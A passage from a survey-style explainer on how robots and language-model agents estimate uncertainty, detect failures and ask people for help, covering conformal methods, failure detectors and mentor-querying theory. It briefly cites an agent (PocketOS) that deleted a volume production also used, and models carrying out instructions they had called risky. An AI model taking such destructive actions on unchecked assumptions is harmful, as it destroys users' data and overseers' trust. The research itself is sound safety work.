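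Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use a related method to limit both false alarms and failures that the detector doesn't catch in time. Both limits held in every run in which the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57–71% of runs for other detectors. The false-alarm limit wasn't guaranteed on tasks absent from calibration, where it held in only 40–86% of certified runs, but this was still much better than the 0–21% for the other detectors.

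Engineers could use the same methods to limit how often a detector misses damage, by calibrating it on runs that caused damage. By the formula above, a 5% limit needs at least 19 such runs and a 1% limit at least 99, all from conditions like those the robot will face. Few developers are likely to have that many for a new kind of object. Conformal prediction can also produce a set of plausible actions, so that the agent asks a person when the set contains more than one.

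### Detectors for robot models

Ensembles of vision-language-action models (VLAs) need a lot of compute, because engineers have to train and run several large models. Many VLAs also produce continuous arm movements, which come without explicit probabilities. Several groups have therefore built detectors that need less compute, and they often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, or on altered versions such as LIBERO-PRO.

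A common measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

#### Small changes to one model's weights

Lee and Har imitate an ensemble by adding small random changes to some of the weights in a single trained VLA. The original and four altered copies receive the same images and instruction, and each predicts the next series of movements. The variance among these predictions is the uncertainty score, and the robot carries out only the original's movements. They expect small changes to the weights to have little effect on the predictions where training has firmly settled what to do.

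In 6,000 simulated runs of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-PRO, this method had an average AUROC of 0.87. Sampling several movements from the unaltered model, which mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, gave 0.81. The results varied a lot, and this method reached only 0.64 in one group of tasks with moved objects.

Lee and Har also trained $\pi_{0.5}$ to use a real robot arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup it had never seen. It failed in 20 of 50 runs. Disagreement among the altered copies had an AUROC of 0.86, while a simpler novelty detector had 0.95. That detector is a small network trained to match the output of a fixed random network on features from successful runs. Its error is larger when the features are unfamiliar, and this error is the score.

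When the detectors caught a failure, the one using altered copies did so about halfway through the run on average, and the novelty detector did so 60% of the way through. A robot could break something well before then. The test also doesn't show whether either detector would respond to a cup's fragility, since the only difference Lee and Har name is the cups' colour.

#### Distance from the training data

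*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines two signals. One is the distance between the VLA's current internal features and their average in the training data, scaled by how much those features normally vary. The other is how much successive plans differ where they overlap. A VLA typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so the overlapping parts should roughly match. The detector raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold. It needs no examples of failure and adds only 1–2% to the time the model takes to choose its movements.

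In tests on six real-robot tasks with two VLAs, comparing plans detected failures well when the robot became jerky, while feature distance did better when the robot kept retrying the same movement. Combining the two gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.63 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the detector can miss failures with consistent features and plans, such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. A smooth push that dirties a rug would also produce consistent plans, so only feature distance could flag it, and only if the rug changed the features enough.

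Keller and colleagues measure how unfamiliar an observation is by comparing its features with those of individual training demonstrations. The score is near 1 when the training data contains nothing similar and near 0 when the model has trained on that observation. With a single training example, the score is almost exactly $1 - k^2$, where $k$ is the similarity between the example and the new observation, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a score of about 0.75. Engineers can add this score to a finished model without retraining it. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for an ensemble of two vision-language-action models.

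The study compared several uncertainty scores for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten simulated tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that tasks with higher uncertainty scores always had lower success rates.

| Score | Correlation with failure across tasks |
|---|---|
| Distance from training demonstrations | 0.77 |
| Disagreement between two VLAs | 0.75 |
| Spread of one VLA's sampled movements | 0.43 |
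| Entropy of the language part's tokens | −0.09 |
| Perplexity of the language part's tokens | −0.14 |
| Scarcity of training demonstrations for the task | 0.82 |

Token entropy and perplexity, which measure how uncertain a model is about its text, were useless here. Counting the demonstrations for each task worked at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores. The better scores apparently reflected which tasks the model had been trained on, which is useful when the number of demonstrations is unknown. They were much worse at separating good starting positions from bad ones within a task, where the distance and ensemble scores had an AUROC of only 0.54–0.61, partly because the same starting position often led to success in one run and failure in another.

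When Keller and colleagues altered the images, scenes and instructions, AUROC within tasks rose to 0.75–0.79. But unfamiliar inputs didn't always hurt performance. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without reducing success, while blacking out that camera raised the scores and made the robot fail every time.

In one alteration especially relevant to side effects, Keller and colleagues moved another object next to the one the robot had to pick up, where the robot might hit it. The distance scores distinguished these scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the ensemble. A nearby object can therefore affect the scores, at least by making the image unusual. But the experiment measured task success, so a run in which the robot knocked the object over and finished the task would have counted as a success.

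#### Detectors that learn from failures

Other detectors are trained on examples of failure. SAFE (2025), which later studies often use for comparison, is a small network trained on a VLA's internal features from successful and failed runs. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) reports tests in which SAFE caught 70% of failures on LIBERO, with false alarms in 18% of successful runs, and 90% of failures on LIBERO-PRO, with false alarms in 11%.

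According to Podolinsky and colleagues, SAFE learns from every moment of a failed run, including those after the robot's mistake. They suspected this teaches a detector to recognise a run that has already failed, so they trained theirs only on the part before the mistake. On unfamiliar tasks, this improved their measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. They define a failure as an obvious mistake or a loss of progress that calls for intervention. A broken vase could count as an obvious mistake, but their examples of failures are failed grasps, failed placements and a lack of progress.

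Collecting failures to learn from can be expensive and dangerous, and the collection may not cover the next kind of failure. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) had models judge whether 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources had succeeded. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general vision-language models, and worse than the models they started from. The test did not involve predicting failures, but the results suggest that such training may not carry over well to new settings.

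#### Deciding before the robot moves

The detectors above mostly watch a run as it unfolds. The system built by Izzo and colleagues makes its decision before the robot moves. It compares features of the image and instruction with clusters of features from earlier successful runs. A small network then uses the distance from those clusters to choose whether to act, think or abstain. If it chooses to think, the VLA's vision-language part describes the scene and the steps required, and the system adds this description to the instruction and runs the check again. If the second result is not "act", the robot abstains.

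In simulation with two VLAs, 641 of 682 abstentions prevented a failure. Izzo and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot arm, with 30 runs in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Robot acted | Robot abstained | Abstentions that prevented a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Training objects with unfamiliar distractors | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Objects absent from training and ambiguous instructions | 5 | 25 | 23 |

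This is good evidence that a robot can detect an unfamiliar task before it touches anything. But the detector learned when to act and when to abstain by looking at whether earlier runs had completed the task. If a robot delivered its box but broke a vase, that run would become an example of when to act. The system also decides only once whether to act, so it can't respond to a cat that walks in later.

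#### Rating danger directly

A detector could instead rate how dangerous a situation is. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq (2026) had general vision-language models classify situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and measured their uncertainty about each rating. Farooq concludes that these models can support early safety monitoring, but that the best set-up depends on whether accuracy, reliable confidence or timely warning matters most.

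This comes closer to predicting side effects than a forecast of task success does. It also draws on knowledge that household robots can leave unused, since Chang and colleagues found that the robots' models recognised most hazards when asked. It won't help if the model doesn't know that an object is dangerous, and a confident rating of "safe" has the same weakness as five predictions of 0.99.

### What language-model agents reveal about their uncertainty

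A language model that plans a robot's actions can be uncertain for reasons that call for different responses. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) separately estimate how familiar the task is, how clear the instruction is and how likely the plan is to succeed. If somebody says "Give me something to drink" and both Coke and Sprite are available, the instruction is unclear, and the user can clarify it. If the task is unfamiliar, clarifying the instruction won't help. Yin and colleagues judge their combined score by how closely it follows the plan's success rate, so it does not distinguish successes that cause damage from those that don't.

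*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers and classifies them by the source of the uncertainty, the method for estimating it and the stage of the agent's work at which it arises. Three common signals of uncertainty are token probabilities, agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce each token. They can drop when there are two equally good ways to format a command. They can also be high for a command that does serious damage, since a familiar command to delete a folder gets a high probability whether or not the folder contains junctions to live files. Developers who use a model through a provider may not have access to these probabilities.

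A developer can measure agreement by having the model propose the next action several times and comparing the answers. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 generations. Comparing complete runs may be impossible, because each repetition could send another message or delete another file. The samples also come from the same model, so a gap in its knowledge can affect all of them. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that when a group of agents votes, perfectly correlated votes count as one vote.

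Lin and colleagues tested an agent's stated confidence by asking it at every step for the probability that its current action was right and the probability that the whole task would succeed. They also multiplied together its confidence in each action so far, a common way to estimate the reliability of a whole run. For example, ten steps at 95% give $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. They compared these estimates with a simple forecast based only on the number of steps the agent had taken.

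The agents either answered questions by searching for information or carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home. An AUROC above 0.5 means a signal tended to be more favourable in successful runs.

| Model and tasks | Tasks completed | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 65.7% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51.4% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
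| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 31.7% | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counting steps predicted failure well on household tasks because failing agents tended to keep going until they reached the 50-step limit. The count is a useful benchmark but a poor safeguard, since it becomes informative only after the agent has taken many steps. Llama's stated confidence was misleading because it was generally higher in runs that failed. On the question-answering tasks, stated confidence seemed slightly better than counting steps, but the difference could be due to chance.

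These three are small or fairly old models. Lin and colleagues also gave the questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model. Its stated confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones better than the step count did, but early in a run the model overestimated its chance of success by about 25 percentage points. A model's stated confidence can therefore help in deciding which of two runs to check first, even if the percentages are wrong.

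Averages can hide such errors. Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 points in its first ten steps on household tasks and overestimated it by 42 in its last ten. All four models were overconfident late in their runs, when a warning would have been most useful.

The household tasks also show how confident the agents were when they first went wrong. A program that could compute the remaining route to the goal identified the first error in a run, defined as the first step that made the route longer. This error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Confidence in that step averaged 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama, so a rule that stopped them below, say, 70% would probably have missed most of these errors. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with such an error and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. However, this definition would not count a broken plate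 as an error unless breaking it lengthened the route.

An agent can also be confident in an action because it has assumed something false. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Lin and colleagues separate uncertainty about whether the agent has identified the right item from uncertainty about whether the action is right for that item. The PocketOS agent may have been justifiably confident that deleting a staging volume was harmless, but wrong that the volume belonged only to staging. If so, measuring its confidence in the deletion would have revealed little. Asking it separately what evidence it had seen of who used the volume might have revealed that it lacked such evidence.

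Some uncertainty comes from the tools and the environment rather than the model, such as whether a timed-out payment request will still go through. Lin and colleagues note that a model cannot estimate this uncertainty through introspection.

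## Asking a person before acting, and what that can guarantee

An agent that is unsure can stop and ask a person what they want or what an action will do. If the owner tells the rug robot to move "the box" and the room holds two boxes, only the owner knows which one they meant. But the owner may not know whether a muddy box will stain the rug, because that is a fact about the world rather than about what they want.

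Most research on clarifying questions is about what the person wants. The methods below can help a robot detect when an instruction has two plausible readings, and some limit how often it will choose the wrong one. They are much less useful when the robot understands the instruction but doesn't know what will happen when it carries it out.

### KnowNo and the set of remaining options

Much of the recent work builds on KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model plans the robot's next step as follows:

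1. The model reads a written description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four possible next steps, A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software records the probability it gives each letter. Comparing letters avoids a problem with comparing whole sentences, whose probability depends heavily on their length.
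3. The software keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$, where $\hat{q}$ is a conformal threshold computed from about 400 example scenarios with known answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option isn't among them. If the answer is E, the person supplies the missing step.

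Suppose somebody says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.75, an option needs a probability of at least 0.25 to stay. For simplicity, suppose option E has a probability of zero.

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.45 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | Yes |
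| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.15 | No |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first would remain, and the robot would act without asking.

Engineers choose a target success rate, and the threshold ensures that the remaining options include the right one at least that often. If the person always picks the right option when they see it, and the robot can carry it out, the robot succeeds at least that often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

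KnowNo was tested on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which it knew only in part. The other fetched and threw away things in an office kitchen.

| Task | Target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
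| | | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The help rate is the share of decisions on which the robot asks a person. KnowNo reached its target for correct plans in both tasks, but in the kitchen the robot's completion rate fell below that target because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The robot also asked for help often, with at least one question in 92% of runs of the sorting task.

The guarantee holds even with a poor model. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, but KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time with it. The help rate rose from 67% to 86%, however, because a threshold that compensates for a worse model lets more options through.

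### Effects that no option mentions

Ren and colleagues tested several kinds of ambiguous instructions. "A few blocks" leaves the exact number unspecified, "next to the green bowl" leaves the side unspecified, and "it is rotten" could refer to an apple or a bottle of water. The person who gave the instruction can resolve each ambiguity by saying what they meant.

In the microwave example, the wrong choice could start a fire, but the robot asks only which bowl to use, not what metal does in a microwave. If the metal bowl is the only one on the counter, the instruction is clear, and the model may well give "put the metal bowl in the microwave" a probability of 0.9. That leaves one option, so the robot would start a fire without asking. It would ask only if the model took the danger into account and moved enough probability to another option. Chang and colleagues' household tests, in which models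 often carried out instructions they had called risky, suggest that the model might not do this.

The rug robot has the same problem. Its options might be "push the box to the door" at 0.97 and three unlikely alternatives. None of them mentions the rug, so uncertainty about which to choose can't lead the robot to ask about it. If the robot asked, for example, which side of the door the box should go on, the owner might notice that the rug was in the way, but nothing in the question would point to it.

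Calibration doesn't help here because it relies on someone marking the right option in each example scenario. If they are thinking only about where the box should end up, they will mark the direct route as right, and the robot will count as successful even when it ruins a rug. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, so the guarantee doesn't cover a scene whose description leaves out the rug.

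### Asking less often

KnowNo does not retrain the language model, and a model that was never trained with such thresholds in mind tends to leave too many options. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma3-1B, to leave fewer. During training, they regularly recomputed the threshold and penalised the model when a wrong action passed it alongside the right one. The penalty was close to zero when the right action had not passed, so that the model would learn to include the right action before learning to exclude wrong ones.

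The model controlled an agent in a simulated grid of coloured keys, balls and boxes. At each step it chose among six actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking something up. Before fine-tuning, it needed help on every step. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the new method added to it.

| Target success rate | Help rate, ordinary fine-tuning | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions CoFineLLM completed without asking |
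|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 85% to 95% made the agent ask for help almost ten times as often. Because a mission has many steps, a help rate of 9.7% meant that the agent interrupted somebody in about half of its missions.

Wang and colleagues also tried 80 missions in a different grid, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Their method lowered the help rate to 6.0%, from 11.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the agent succeeded in 98.1% of missions, although the conformal guarantee did not cover this new setting. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about side effects. The objects had new names, but the six actions and the kinds of mission stayed the same, and picking up a fire hydrant has exactly the same effect as picking up a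 ball.

### Telling an unclear instruction from an inability

A robot may also understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out. A clarifying question is then useless, and the person has to show the robot what to do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that chooses between acting, asking and requesting a demonstration.

The robot generates ten candidate movements. A learned model predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes each prediction in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The vision-language model then chooses among these descriptions and "none of the above", and a conformal threshold determines which options remain. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person which they want. If only "none of the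 above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues found that the vision-language model was overconfident when they directly asked it to choose. If the instruction was "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, the model chose that hole without accounting for the possibility that the person was left-handed. They therefore had it list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning was, and judge the movements separately for each meaning.

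In one task, a real robot put a cup in one of two bins. Yuan and colleagues gave it 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones.

| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own movements, no checking | 35% | 35% |
| Vision-language model chooses, no threshold | 80% | 50% |
| With threshold and questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

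With 20 trials in each cell, a difference of 15 percentage points is only three trials, so the separate contributions of asking and learning are uncertain. The saving in human effort is clearer. People controlled the robot in 6% of its steps, counting each question as one step, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several trained controllers disagreed. Because these are shares of steps, they aren't comparable with KnowNo's help rates. Disagreement between controllers led to unnecessary requests because there are many good ways to pick up a cup.

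This system comes closer to asking about effects because its options describe outcomes. If a description mentioned that the robot would knock over a glass, the person could reject that movement. But the robot predicts the effects itself and asks the person only to choose between the predicted outcomes. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions come true and that the descriptions are correct and complete. A description that names the right hole but omits the scratch on the table would pass every check.

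### Asking which changes are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require moving one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile, or opening a door that the owner may want shut.

The robot sorts the features of the house into ones it may change, ones it must not change and ones it doesn't know about. It treats the unknown ones as forbidden until the owner says otherwise. This is safe, but it may leave the robot with only a very slow route or none at all, so it needs to ask. Asking about every feature would be "unbearably tedious" for the owner, according to Zhang and colleagues, so the robot works out which answers could matter.

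The robot finds the features that matter by planning repeatedly. It first plans with nothing forbidden, and the best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet matters. It then forbids crossing the carpet, and the best route moves the first box and opens a door, so these matter too. The robot keeps forbidding combinations of the features it has found until no new ones turn up. In the example, a third box and another door never appear in any best route, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

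If the robot can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it can ask about one feature. Crossing the carpet takes 4 minutes, going through the door takes 6, and a route that changes nothing takes 10.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door was allowed. The robot takes 10 minutes when asking about the door would have led to 6, a regret of 4.
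- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet was allowed. The robot takes 10 minutes when it could have taken 4, a regret of 6.

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets placed at random, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A follow-up, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the robot knows of no safe route. The robot then tries to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible.

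These questions name a side effect, unlike KnowNo's, but they are still about what the owner wants. Zhang and colleagues give the robot a complete model of the house, so it can already predict that crossing the carpet will dirty it and needs to find out only whether the owner minds. If the model wrongly predicted that the carpet would stay clean, the carpet would not count as a changed feature, and the robot would drive across it without asking.

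### Learning from approvals and corrections

A person can also approve or reject a robot's actions to teach it about side effects it cannot name. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in the rug problem and in a driving problem where a fast car splashes pedestrians. An oracle that knew the right answers stood in for the person.

With **approval**, the robot picks a situation and an action at random and asks a person whether the action would be acceptable. A strict reviewer rejects any action with a side effect, while a lenient one rejects only severe cases. With **corrections**, the robot carries out its plan while the person watches. If the robot takes an unacceptable action, the person stops it and says what to do instead. With **demonstrations**, the person does the task a few times, and the robot treats every difference from its own plan as a likely side effect.

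The robot gives each rejected action a fixed penalty, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't asked about, and plans again. It still puts its task first, so the designer has to set how much worse it may perform to avoid harm. If the best route takes 20 seconds and the best harmless one takes 23, an allowance of 3 seconds is enough to avoid all harm.

Corrections needed the fewest examples because each one included an acceptable alternative. Strict approval greatly reduced the damage after about 500 questions, while lenient approval left the mild side effects in place. Demonstrations were unreliable even in large numbers because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never went. Strict approval penalized a slightly dirty rug as much as a ruined one, so when every route did some harm, the robot had no reason to choose the least harmful one.

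A rejection gives the robot information about an action's effect even though nobody describes that effect. The owner knows that boxes dirty rugs and says no, so the robot learns to keep boxes off that kind of floor. This is probably the closest any of these methods comes to getting an answer to "what will this do?" But the robot learns only a penalty, not the effect behind it, so it can't infer that a muddy shoe rack would leave the same stain or that a clean box would leave none.

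The robot also has to perceive what the person is reacting to. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the features used in training, the robot became worse at avoiding the damage.

Corrections also come late, since the person has to see an unacceptable action before stopping it. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. It's acceptable for an agent to dirty a rug while learning what to avoid, but not to delete a database.

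### When a single mistake cannot be undone

Most theory about learning agents assumes that they can recover from any mistake, so an agent may try everything and make up for its early losses later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including harm as local as a crashed robotic vehicle.

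In their model, the agent faces a new situation in each round. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through round $t$ without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Small risks matter when the chances for each round are multiplied together. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each round has an excellent average, but its chance of getting through all of 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

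The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent could trivially meet the first goal by asking every time, or the second by never asking.

The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor. If it gets through a round, it doesn't find out whether the risk was one in a million or one in two.

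#### Why it is impossible in general

In the worst case, no agent can both ask rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks its mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, there is a problem on which its regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. On that problem, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

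In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other, so it has to guess in every section where it has never asked.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so about 900,000 rounds are guesses, and about 450,000 of those are wrong. In this construction, a wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 40,000. Taking that risk 450,000 times leaves a chance of about $e^{-11}$, or roughly 1 in 60,000, of avoiding catastrophe, so the 1,000 questions make almost no difference.

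#### When asking is enough

The problem in these sections is impossible to solve because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern to learn. The positive result requires two conditions that rule out such behaviour.

One condition is that the agent must know in advance the range of policies the mentor might follow, and this range must be narrow enough for the agent to learn the mentor's policy in ordinary settings, where mistakes aren't catastrophic. Theorists measure the breadth of the range by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the range includes a policy matching every possible pattern of actions. In the impossible problem, this number grows without limit. If it is finite, and the situations don't cluster too tightly in places an adversary might choose, the agent can learn the mentor's policy from a limited number of answers. A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension,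 allows an adversary to choose the situations freely.

The other condition, local generalisation, is that an answer from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, there must be a number $L$ such that

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the difference it makes in situation $x$ to use the mentor's action from situation $x'$ instead of the correct one. The right side is $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, using the action from $x'$ adds at most one percentage point of risk.

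Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent whose regret and rate of questions both go to zero. Most of the time it follows a standard learning algorithm, which compares candidate policies with the mentor's answers and favors the ones that match. It occasionally asks the mentor at random times to keep learning. Before it acts, it also finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one.

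#### Why the proof works

The added risk is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the most risk a single mistake can add. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes. The distance rule limits the risk from each one, because the agent acts on its own only when the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby situation. If $r$ is the largest distance at which the agent will still act on its own, each mistake adds at most $L \times r$ to the risk.

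A smaller $r$ makes each mistake less harmful but causes more questions. The number of questions is also limited. When the mentor confirms the agent's choice, that answer covers the surrounding area, and only so many of these areas fit in a space of limited size. When the mentor chooses something else, the learning algorithm has made a mistake, and it makes few mistakes.

The proof then sets $r$ so that the loss from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives rates that are easy to work with. The following table assumes that a single number describes each situation and that $L$ is 1, and it omits constants and slowly growing factors.

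| Rounds | Agent asks beyond a distance of | Mistakes | Added risk | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

The total risk is lower when the agent has to act for more rounds, because it knows the number of rounds in advance. An agent that has to last for 100 million rounds is far more cautious from the start.

#### From staying safe to being useful

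An agent that does nothing may be perfectly safe, but it isn't useful. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions permanently rule out others. For example, an agent might face two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If it can't ask, it has no way to know which is which before choosing, and it can't reverse its choice.

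Plaut and colleagues first take any good learning algorithm that receives the right answer in every round and turn it into one that learns from occasional answers. They then add the distance rule, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that any agent with this general ability to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm. The comparison is strict because it sets the agent's whole history against the history the mentor would have had. Reward lost to an irreversible mistake therefore counts against the agent, even if it does as well as possible afterward.

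### What the theorems assume

The distance rule needs a measure of similarity that reflects the features that matter. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-rays showing spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly place the two close together. The agent needs correct distances, though it doesn't have to know which features matter. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, and acknowledge that nobody has one.

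The assumption fails for the rug robot because its features put a push over bare floor and the same push over a rug at a distance of zero. If the mentor has approved the push over bare floor, the robot will treat the rug as familiar and won't ask. The two pushes differ in risk despite the zero distance, so no value of $L$ can satisfy the condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to this robot.

The guarantee can also fail when the theorem's premises are false. The theorem in the 2025 paper assumes that the agent can observe the whole situation, but the PocketOS agent may not have been able to distinguish a volume that production also used from one that only staging used. An agent that had safely deleted several staging volumes would have found this one familiar.

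The agent may also have to ask too many questions. In the 2025 paper, the share of rounds in which it asks one shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the agent would ask in about 3% of a million rounds. With ten, it would ask in 53%, and getting down to 10% would take $10^{22}$ rounds. A robot's camera image has far more than ten dimensions. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need many fewer questions, particularly if it began with a set of recorded answers. Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

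The theorems assume that the mentor answers whenever the agent asks and follows a fixed policy, but they don't assume that the policy is good. They guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor also pushes muddy boxes over rugs, the agent will learn to do the same with almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

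### The limits of the person who answers

All of these guarantees depend on the person answering correctly. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right option when it is offered. In their kitchen task, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time and asked for help on 67% of decisions. If the person had answered one in ten of those questions wrongly, correct plans could have fallen to about 80%, below the 85% target. Changing the threshold would not have corrected those answers.

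The person an agent asks may well not know what an action will do. Suppose the PocketOS agent had asked, "May I delete this staging volume?" A developer who also believed the volume belonged only to staging would have said yes, and the result would have been the same. The agent would have done better to ask, "May I delete this volume? I haven't checked what else uses it or where its backups are." The developer could then see what the agent was assuming and, if unable to answer, would at least know what to look up.

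Whether asking helps therefore depends partly on why the agent overlooks a side effect. If it has a false premise, stating the premise gives the person a chance to spot the mistake. If it has knowledge it isn't using, having to write down the likely effects before asking may be enough to make it notice them, since the household models recognised most hazards when asked about them. Missing knowledge is the hardest case, because the agent can't mention an effect it doesn't know about, and the person has to think of it unprompted from a description that omits it.

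People may also approve requests out of habit. The experiments here can't measure how often this happens, because they assume faithful answers or use an oracle. If one request in 200 deserves refusal, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5% of the time and saves a lot of effort. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have prompted the user more than once per harmless run on average, and approving would presumably have been right nearly every time. Engineers could measure the habit by occasionally inserting a request that clearly deserves refusal, with the action disabled, and counting how many people approve it.

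If a designer lowers the threshold for asking in order to make the agent safer, the agent asks more often and each question probably gets less attention. None of the guarantees includes this effect, because they treat the quality of the answers as independent of their number. The 500 approvals that Saisubramanian and colleagues' robot needed would take about 80 minutes at ten seconds each. The largest number they tested, 7,000, would take over 19 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end.

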